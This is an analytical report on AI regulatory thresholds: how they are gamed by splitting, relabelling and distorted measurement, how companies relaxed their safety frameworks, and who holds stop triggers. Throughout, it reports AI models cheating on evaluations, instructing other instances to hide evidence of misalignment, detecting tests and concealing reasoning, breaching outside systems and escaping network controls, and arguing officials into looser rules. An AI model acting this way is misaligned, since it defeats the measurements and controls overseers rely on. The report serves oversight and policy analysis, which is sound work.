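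A defender may prefer an imprecise line, because it leaves the other side guessing and doesn't oblige the defender to act. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote a US envoy who said Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". Iran could not tell from this how far it could go, but the United States could decide after each advance that it was still comfortable. A regulator that watches for "excessive" delegation to AI could likewise put off acting by deciding after each increase that delegation was not yet excessive.

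Altman tested his theory on the Berlin Blockade, the Cuban Missile Crisis and his records of land grabs. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 were in geographically ambiguous places, either islands between two countries' main territories or stretches of unclear border. That fits the theory, but states are also more likely to be in conflict already where a border is unclear, so the ambiguity may not have caused all of these seizures. His records contain only a few cases of one state repeatedly taking small slices of another's territory. States that seize land usually do it once and quickly. A company could do something similar by installing AI throughout a department and betting that nobody would order the department to remove it.

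The size of a step may be a poor guide to how much it matters. FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) criticises analysts who define provocations short of war by their scale, because states don't always go to war over the largest ones. Likewise, allowing an AI agent to create other agents may matter more than allowing it to make a thousand small purchases. Conduct below a line can also weaken the line. According to RAND, an American research organisation, Russia, China and Iran have used measures short of war to exploit and stretch US thresholds.

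Altman warns that a clear statement of policy is "no panacea". He thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, and cites the Western troops in West Berlin as a precedent. The troops could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but the attacker would have had to fight them, which would have made a wider war likely. He adds that deploying such troops can provoke the other side. For AI, the closest equivalent is a consequence that takes effect without a new decision, such as a contract that freezes an agent's permissions when its spending reaches a set total.

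### When the regulated party is an AI system

A firm that wants to split its business needs lawyers, managers and accountants, any of whom may disclose the plan, but an AI system can divide work among many copies of itself with little effort. The copies may pursue the same goal without discussing it, because they run on the same model, so investigators might find none of the messages that usually prove collusion between people. Copies can also cooperate explicitly. According to METR (2026), the incidents OpenAI reported with its model GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

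An AI system may not need to break any rules itself if it can find people who benefit from helping it. A manager who wants lower costs may split a budget on an AI system's advice and sincerely believe the decision was his own. The records would show only an ordinary business decision made by a person.

A capable AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Bergemann and colleagues, in their work on caps, assume that a system can hide a capability but can't fake one. On that assumption, a regulator could rely on a capability test to show that a model is above a threshold, but not to show that it is below.

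Bergemann and colleagues also explore whether AI agents could help expose one another. In their model, a designer rewards each agent for accurate reports about the others. If rewards are unlimited and each type of agent has different beliefs about the others, the designer can get the agents to do anything they are able to do. They present this as an idealised benchmark. The method may be least useful against copies of a single model, which probably have very similar beliefs.

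### A measurement that could not support a threshold

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a model can spoil a measurement without trying to stay under a limit. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

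The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
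| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR's tests can measure reliably |

If a law required an outside review of any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but would need a review under either alternative. The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring method makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

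Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for a barefoot person and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model probably wasn't far more capable than its competitors. Experts could therefore make a reasonable judgement about the model, but the figures were no use as a threshold.

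METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A rule that relaxed oversight as reported incidents fell could reward concealment. METR says a traditional test before release can't rule out concealment, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

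OpenAI, the company being tested, also had some control over what METR could publish, because its communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that used such a test for a legal threshold would need the right to publish the result without the developer's consent.

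### Countermeasures and their costs

Graduated duties reduce the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Under the imaginary law, a company's hundredth agent brings an audit bill of $200,000 and earns only $40,000 a year. Lawmakers could instead charge companies $4,000 for each agent above 50 and use the money to pay for audits. A company with 100 agents would still pay $200,000, but the hundredth agent would add only $4,000 to the bill, so few companies would stop at 99.

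The drawback is that a graduated duty would burden companies with 51 to 99 agents too, and the regulator would have to check many more counts. It also removes the clear point at which everyone expects a refusal. Graduation suits reporting and review requirements better than it suits a cap, because a cap's main strength is that people can easily see when someone has crossed it.

To counter splitting, regulators can add up everything that belongs to one owner. To do this, they need a register that identifies the owners behind shell companies, and they have to decide whether two firms with a shared investor count as one. They also have to choose what period the total covers. If banks totalled cash deposits over a month instead of a day, a café that deposited $2,000 a day would trigger a report in its second week of business. A longer period catches more deliberate splitting but also flags many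 more people who aren't trying to avoid a report.

Random audits are useful against relabelling and distorted measurements because nobody knows in advance which records an auditor will check. If a company has mislabelled 2% of its AI decisions, an auditor who examines 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled decision (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). The audit should use records of real work, since a model may detect a purpose-built test. This means auditors see customers' private information, and someone has to pay them to examine records that are mostly correct.

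An audit also deters only if the penalty is large enough. If a company gains $1 million by hiding agents and has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $10 million to make hiding them unprofitable on average. A small company may not be able to pay that much, in which case frequent audits work better than large fines.

Using several measures makes it harder for a company to sustain a false figure. A company that under-reports its AI agents would also have to explain its computing bills, its access records and the number of payments it makes. But more measures mean more false alarms. If each of three independent measures gives a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time. If the regulator acts only when at least two of the three give an alarm, the false alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but a company can then avoid action by distorting any two.

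A general anti-avoidance clause covers schemes that nobody foresaw. Many countries have one in their tax law. It lets officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax, even if each step is legal. The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose thresholds include 45 million monthly users, has a narrower clause that forbids companies from dividing their services to stay below them.

Such a clause makes the law less predictable, because a company may not know whether officials will consider a reorganisation genuine. It also turns part of a precise rule into a standard, which gives a persuasive AI system something to argue about. Lawmakers can limit that risk by letting officials use the clause to bring a company above the threshold, but never to excuse one that has crossed it.

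These measures mostly try to prevent gaming or make it unprofitable, with punishment as a backup. *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025) similarly argues that law will probably work best against aggression short of war by denying aggressors their gains. A payment system can deny gains to the owner of AI agents by refusing any transfer that would put the agents over the owner's total limit. If a regulator instead has to identify the owner and sue after the money has moved, the owner has much more time to benefit.

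### When a gamed line is still worth having

Whether a cluster below a line is a failure depends on what the line is for. French legislators didn't intend to keep firms below 50 employees, so the lost growth was an unwanted side effect. If legislators capped each company at 99 AI agents to limit AI spending power, a cluster at 99 would mean the cap was working. Limiting all the companies together would still require a separate line on the total.

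Splitting does more damage because the total keeps growing, but it often leaves useful evidence. A company that divided its agents between two subsidiaries a week after the law passed would struggle to claim it didn't know about the threshold. The reorganisation might also alert the regulator to agents it would otherwise have missed.

Relabelling and distorted measurements can make a line worse than useless, because the official figure stays low while AI systems gain power. Suppose a company reports 95 agents for two years while its payments to its AI supplier triple. The cause may be innocent, such as a price rise, or each agent may be doing more work. But if the same gap appeared at many companies, the number of agents would no longer be a good measure of AI systems' spending power, and the regulator should replace it with the value of the payments agents make.

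Sometimes nobody can produce a reliable figure, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The regulator could treat the line as crossed until someone can measure the quantity reliably. That would give developers a reason to build models that outsiders can test, but it would penalise a developer who had honestly tried and failed to stop a model from cheating. The penalty would be modest if crossing the line only started a review, but severe if it halted the model's release.

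## How lines are relaxed after they are drawn

Relaxing a line changes the line itself, unlike gaming, which leaves it in place. The change is usually made in public and often for reasons that sound sensible. The table shows five ways it can happen, using the imaginary audit law for companies with 100 or more AI agents as an example.

| Route | What happens to the audit law |
|---|---|
| Raising the level | Legislators require audits only from 500 agents |
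| Narrowing the definition | Agents that spend less than $1,000 a month no longer count |
| Granting waivers | A ministry exempts companies that face foreign competition |
| Postponing the start | The first audits move from next year to three years from now |
| Leaving a breach unpunished | A company with 300 agents skips its audit, and nobody acts |

Only the first route changes the number, so anyone who judges the law by its headline threshold will miss the other four.

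### Two AI laws that changed before they applied

Colorado passed the first general state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start by five months. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued on free speech and other constitutional grounds, and a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement. A few days later legislators introduced a replacement, which Polis signed on 14 May. According to National Law Review, the new law drops the general duties of care for developers and users of AI. It sets narrower obligations for automated technology used in consequential decisions, with regulations that take effect in January 2027.

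The EU's Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The start date for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. That is a fair reason, since it is hard to meet an unfinished standard, but decisions keep passing to AI in the meantime. If AI's share of some type of decision doubled every four months, as in the city's purchasing, it would grow from 2.5% to about 29% during a 16-month delay, even after allowing for the levelling off.

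### Why lines tend to loosen

People can see what a line costs much more easily than what it prevents. Suppose a safety rule costs an industry $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. The rule is worth keeping because it prevents an average of $15 million in damage a year. Companies can document the $10 million, but nobody can identify which accidents the rule prevented. The chance of ten years without an accident is 95% with the rule and 82% without it (0.995¹⁰ and 0.98¹⁰). Ten accident-free years are therefore very weak evidence for or against the rule, though opponents can cite them as proof that it is unnecessary.

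Competition adds to the pressure. Rodriguez (2026) notes that a company that holds back a model loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a month's pause could put a company more than a month behind, because a rival's systems might do several months' work in that time. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading towards potentially record-breaking stock market listings, though OpenAI has postponed its own beyond this year, and that the White House doesn't want to lose its lead over China. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) observes that a company's safeguards protect the public less if its competitors have none. Each company that relaxes its rules therefore gives the others a better argument for doing the same.

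One exception also makes the next easier to justify, because a company that is refused a waiver can point to a competitor that received one. The problem of the 100 steps then applies to the limit itself. If a city raises its 20% cap on AI purchasing by a tenth of its current level each year, the cap reaches 52% after ten years, although no single increase exceeds five percentage points.

### Three older lines

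In 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks above $100 billion. There was a good case for some increase. Barney Frank, one of the law's two main authors, agreed that $50 billion was too low. But adjusting for inflation since 2010 would have raised the threshold to only about $58 billion.

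Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015, arguing that his bank's business carried little risk. The bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review that April attributed the failure first to the bank's managers. It also found that supervisors had been slow to make the bank fix known problems, and that looser rules and a less assertive approach after the 2018 law had impeded supervision. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Supervisors would have had an objective reason to intervene months earlier, though that doesn't prove the old threshold would have saved the bank.

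The EU's limit on budget deficits, 3% of GDP, has not changed since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. French officials had devised the figure about a decade earlier for domestic use, with little economic theory behind it. Governments can change it only unanimously, so they have relaxed it in other ways. When France and Germany exceeded the limit in 2003, finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against them, and a reform in 2005 widened the exceptions. The EU suspended the rules during the pandemic, and in 2025 more than half of its members obtained extra room for defence spending. No government had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by 2025. Governments have kept within the limit in roughly 60% of country-years since the late 1990s, though the share varies with the period counted.

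Even so, the limit affected what governments did. The economists Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender estimated how deficits would have been distributed without it, and found that the limit led to more deficits close to 3% and fewer large ones, but also fewer surpluses. A weakly enforced limit can therefore still restrain the worst cases, though it may also encourage cautious governments to borrow more.

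The American cap on television ownership began in 1985, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred any company from owning stations that reached more than 25% of households. Congress raised the cap to 35% in 1996. The FCC tried to raise it to 45% in 2003, but after a public outcry Congress settled on 39%, which let two companies already above 35% keep all their stations.

The cap is also looser than it looks because the FCC counts only half the households that a UHF station reaches. This discount exists because UHF signals used to be weaker, a disadvantage that digital broadcasting removed in 2009. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but restored it in 2017, so a company with only UHF stations can reach 78% of households. In 2025 the FCC began reconsidering whether to change or abolish the cap. That August, the largest station owner, Nexstar, agreed to buy its rival Tegna,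 which would bring Nexstar's reach to about 80% of households before the discount. The purchase needed either a looser cap or a waiver.

### How AI companies rewrote their own rules

AI companies can relax their rules faster than Congress or the EU, because they write the rules themselves. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities. When the company revised it in April 2025, it added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to a company post quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more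 protective".

These conditions are stricter than those of a simple escape clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Several companies with similar clauses could also lower one another's standards. Suppose three companies each have safeguards that score 100 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 50. All three could drop to 60 and truthfully say they were still more protective than the fourth.

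The same revision removed persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI tracks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the 2023 version had a Critical level for a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow transfer of influence would probably fail that test until very late, since people could still reverse it before then. OpenAI does list harmful manipulation as a risk in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

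Anthropic has revised its scaling policy more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog that covers every version since 2023. Here are some of the changes that loosened the policy or made it less definite.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and acquire resources triggers more tests, no longer automatic stricter safeguards | The capability doesn't warrant stricter safeguards at the level first considered |
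| October 2024 | Full evaluations take place every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in levels |
| May 2025 | Security measures need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats don't depend on theft |
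| February 2026 | The pledge to pause now depends on what rivals do | One company's pause could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research isn't crossed if AI progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration |

Anthropic extended the interval after a small breach, when it finished one round of evaluations three days late. It said it did this to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). The reason may well be sound, but a company that changes a deadline after missing it can't learn whether it would have met the old one in later rounds.

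The February 2026 change was much larger. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring it. First, tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study had ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and politics had turned towards growth and competition. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. A RAND report had found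 the highest level of security "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also says the old policy had worked in some respects, for example by pushing the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's policy still commits it to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If the company has clear evidence that it is ahead of all its competitors, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless rival, when competition gives the company most reason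 to hurry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to.

Some outsiders had relied on the old pledge. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion of the change, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics have already concluded that nobody else should be expected to keep a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. All four had also banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between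 2024 and 2026.

A company can also keep its threshold but decide that it doesn't apply to a particular model. xAI set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie in a standard honesty test. According to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI then released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, saying that the limit didn't cover coding models. A later xAI model had a rate of 49%.

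### Did nine of twelve companies move their thresholds?

The best available evidence doesn't support the count in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, which claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

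In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks, commitment by commitment. In nine of the twelve revisions he traced in full for his main results, companies weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened. The claim about nine companies may be a garbled version of this finding. Only seven companies had published more than one labelled version, and four of the twelve revisions were xAI's. Companies had also replaced nine files without changing the version label, but only two of those replacements made a material difference. When Zhu's figures are added up by company, all of the seven except Meta weakened more commitments than they strengthened. These figures cover all kinds of commitments, not only thresholds, and Zhu didn't test whether competition caused the changes.

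Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. The changes often removed numbers from thresholds. Google DeepMind had given twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates" in an update whose announcement described the new levels as sharpened.

Companies also publicised strengthened commitments more than weakened ones. Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions left out what had changed or in which direction for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of all material changes, the accounts did not name even the general type of commitment. California requires companies to justify material changes, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed.

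Zhu's count gives trivial and vital commitments equal weight. It also leaves 173 new commitments out of the 75% figure, so a framework could gain useful protections and still count as weaker. No other person independently coded the changes. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the reliability checks, although Anthropic's own policy was among the documents. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their labels differed from his fairly often on whether a company had fully announced a change, but they also labeled most changes as weakenings.

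### The stops of 2026

Competition does not always keep AI companies from stopping work voluntarily. In 2026, OpenAI did so several times, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. The table separates stops triggered by a written line from those that managers ordered on their own judgement.

| Stop | What prompted it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses work on its model Astra that doesn't meet stricter security rules | Tests couldn't rule out the Critical level for hacking | Written line |
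| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's test results | Mostly judgement after an incident |
| August: Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Its models had breached real systems during tests | Judgement after an incident |
| September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra but limits access to its full hacking abilities | The company rated it Critical | Written line |
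| September: OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models | A model in training got past network controls | Judgement after an incident |
| September: OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Judgement, with no published threshold |

In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that it has since introduced stricter reviews.

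Only Astra's Critical rating clearly involved a published threshold. OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had crossed it, as a cautious company should when a measurement is ambiguous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused only the activities that fell short of its new security requirements. Its written rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the partial pause would have satisfied that rule, because OpenAI had not yet formally rated the model Critical and it also decides when the safeguards are adequate. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

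The stops show that companies will sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. But most of the stops followed a visible failure, such as a breach of someone else's systems. Gradual delegation may never produce such a failure, so managers who react well to incidents could still miss it. A stop that depends on managers' judgement also ends when they change their minds. In August, OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before, but a company could just as easily use a rewrite at that moment to loosen them.

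### Telling erosion from correction

Some lines should be moved, because people often draw them with little evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' rules, warns that outsiders can't tell whether a company has adapted its rules or weakened them unless it publishes what it changed. Even with a full record of the changes, someone has to judge whether the reasons for them are good.

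A correction should rest on new evidence about the danger. Anthropic's 2024 change to its threshold for self-copying models meets this test by the company's own account, because it had concluded that the capability was less dangerous at that level than it first assumed. Its removal of the pause pledge doesn't. Anthropic cited rivals, politics and feasibility. It didn't claim that its models had become safer, and it said that showing some risks were low was getting harder. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good, in which case the original pledge was a mistake, but removing it still left the public with less protection against the same danger.

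The size of the change should also match the evidence. Inflation and experience supported raising the bank threshold somewhat above $50 billion, but raising it fivefold needed much stronger evidence. A threshold that needs only a modest correction can end up being relaxed much further.

Timing also matters, because people are least impartial about a line when they are about to cross it. Congress set the television ownership cap at 39% when two companies were already above 35%. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the higher safety levels, but two weeks earlier it had written that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This shows that the company was changing its rules when it knew it might cross a threshold. It doesn't show that the model prompted the rewrite, because a rewrite of that size takes longer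 than two weeks to prepare.

If later changes only corrected random errors in the original thresholds, about half of them should tighten the thresholds. Zhu found that three-quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened them, which is hard to explain by random error alone. The pattern could still reflect a shared bias, since companies may have promised too much in 2023 and 2024, when promises were easy to make.

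### When an AI system argues for the change

Every relaxation described here came with an argument, and several of the arguments were good. As far as anyone knows, people wrote them, but AI systems could soon write equally good arguments for any relaxation someone wants, justified or not.

Suppose officials receive 100 proposals to relax a rule, of which 20 are sound. Human advocates write a convincing case for 16 of the 20 sound proposals and 16 of the 80 unsound ones. A proposal with a convincing case then has a 50% chance of being sound, compared with 20% for proposals overall. Now suppose AI systems can write a convincing case for 95% of proposals of either kind. Officials see 95 convincing cases, 19 for sound proposals and 76 for unsound ones, so a proposal with a convincing case has only a 20% chance of being sound, the same as any other. If officials approve every proposal that convinces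 them, they approve nearly five times as many unsound ones as before.

A manager who wants a higher limit can ask an assistant to draft the case for it. A misaligned system would be worse, because it could also choose which limits to try to weaken and influence the facts that officials rely on. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems widely used inside AI companies may be able to manipulate "the evidence used to assess their safety", and that they may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments.

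This rests partly on evidence and partly on inference. In experiments, AI systems have out-argued expert human persuaders. Rodriguez reports that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. But no AI system is known to have persuaded people to relax a safety limit, and nobody has tested whether the experimental results apply to a board that deliberates for weeks. AI advice can also favour the stricter rule. When thezvi had OpenAI's o3 model assess the removal of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, o3 called the company's reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

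In the experiments, the effect of AI persuasion on people's opinions faded within months. But a board has to be convinced only on the day it votes, and the new rule stays in force even after its members change their minds. Defenders of the old rule can also use AI systems, and officials may then be unable to choose between two excellent cases. In that situation, the old rule would survive if removing it required independent evidence from its opponents, but it would lapse if keeping it required a renewal.

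## Deciding who acts on a crossing and who may move the line

When a quantity crosses a line, the response can be automatic, as when a payment system refuses any transfer above a cap, or discretionary, as when an official reviews the crossing and chooses what to do. An automatic response is faster, and nobody can argue it away at the last moment, but it also takes effect when the alarm is false.

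### What stock-market halts show

American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They stop again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The exchanges adopted the first version of this rule after the crash of October 1987. No official has to judge whether a fall is justified, no trader can get an exemption, and after a short halt trading resumes without a vote. Falling prices triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

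Critics of such halts worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so push prices towards the threshold. An example came from China in January 2016, when its exchanges began to halt trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and to close for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two levels were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. On 7 January prices passed both levels within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, three days after its first use.

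Other evidence is mixed. A 2003 study of the Taiwan exchange, which forbids trades beyond a daily price limit, found that share prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. A 2007 study of the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit only starts a short auction, found no magnet effect. An industry group that reviewed the American trading halts of March 2020 also found little sign of one. Traders may rush to trade mainly when a limit will shut them out for a long time, but a handful of markets is too few to establish that.

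A cap on AI could cause a similar rush if many people share it. If all the departments of a city share one 20% cap on AI purchasing, a department that waits may find that the others have used it up, so each has a reason to sign contracts early. French firms, by contrast, stay below 50 employees because each firm has its own threshold and pays for crossing it. The city could prevent the rush by dividing the 20% among departments in advance, but some of it would then go unused.

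Responses that are cheap and easy to undo can be automatic. A $5,000 review, for example, can start by itself at every crossing. People should decide whether to impose a long freeze that costs $250,000, but the city can still choose what happens while they deliberate. A slow council delays the expansion if new purchasing authority stops at the crossing until the council votes to resume it, but lets the expansion through if the authority continues until the council votes to stop it.

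### Which incidents deserve a response

Many AI laws are triggered by individual incidents rather than running totals, so someone has to decide which incidents matter. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident calls for an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident? |
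| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as many exclude military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require countries to coordinate? |
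| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that other systems or countries share? |

An incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. The model for this is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Other incidents escalate if the harm is severe and crosses borders. A near miss leads to an alert, and incidents that meet none of the conditions lead to neither escalation nor an alert.

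Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The fourth criterion was most useful for small harms that add up. At the peak, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of people an hour. Each image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, but the framework counts images with a shared cause as one incident. An EU law on digital resilience already requires financial firms to combine related computer failures in this way.

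The exercise illustrates the framework but doesn't show that it is reliable, because the people who designed the framework also judged the incidents. They had trouble with the severity scale too. They report that the Grok images passed the severity test as a group, but that the case didn't reach level 4 in any single category of harm.

Gomez and colleagues found a deeper problem with what they call standing conditions, which are harms that continue constantly at a low level across a large population. For example, OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single event starts or ends such a condition, so a system for reporting incidents would either be triggered constantly or leave regulators unaware of the harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which monitor their fraud losses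 and respond when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would be an abnormal change in how common or severe the harm is.

Gradual delegation to AI is also a standing condition, but a trigger based on abnormal change could miss it. Suppose a regulator responds when AI's share of decisions is 50% above its average over the previous four quarters. A share that grows by 10% every quarter is always about 26% above that average, so it could rise from 2% to nearly 20% in six years without triggering a response. A rule that tolerates slow change therefore needs a fixed baseline. If the regulator compared the share with the original 2% instead, the same 50% threshold would trigger a response in the fifth quarter.

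### Who would hold the trigger

By late November 2026, several American proposals would let someone order an AI company to stop using a dangerous model. None had become law.

| Proposal | Who orders the stop | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft bill backed by Anthropic | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Draft that Anthropic showed to members of Congress |
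| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | An AI system resists shutdown, hides its actions or pursues an unintended goal, or its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | In a House committee since July |
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July, with a revised outline in November |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that people will lose control | Advice to the legislature |

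The Anthropic-backed draft is the narrowest, judging by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report from October. It covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators who find such a risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department can then ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft bars all other federal agencies from suspending models, and it would override some state laws.

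A judge is a good custodian in one respect, since judges don't depend on AI companies for money or on economic growth for re-election. But the process can't start until the evaluators finish their work, and the company they are evaluating may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

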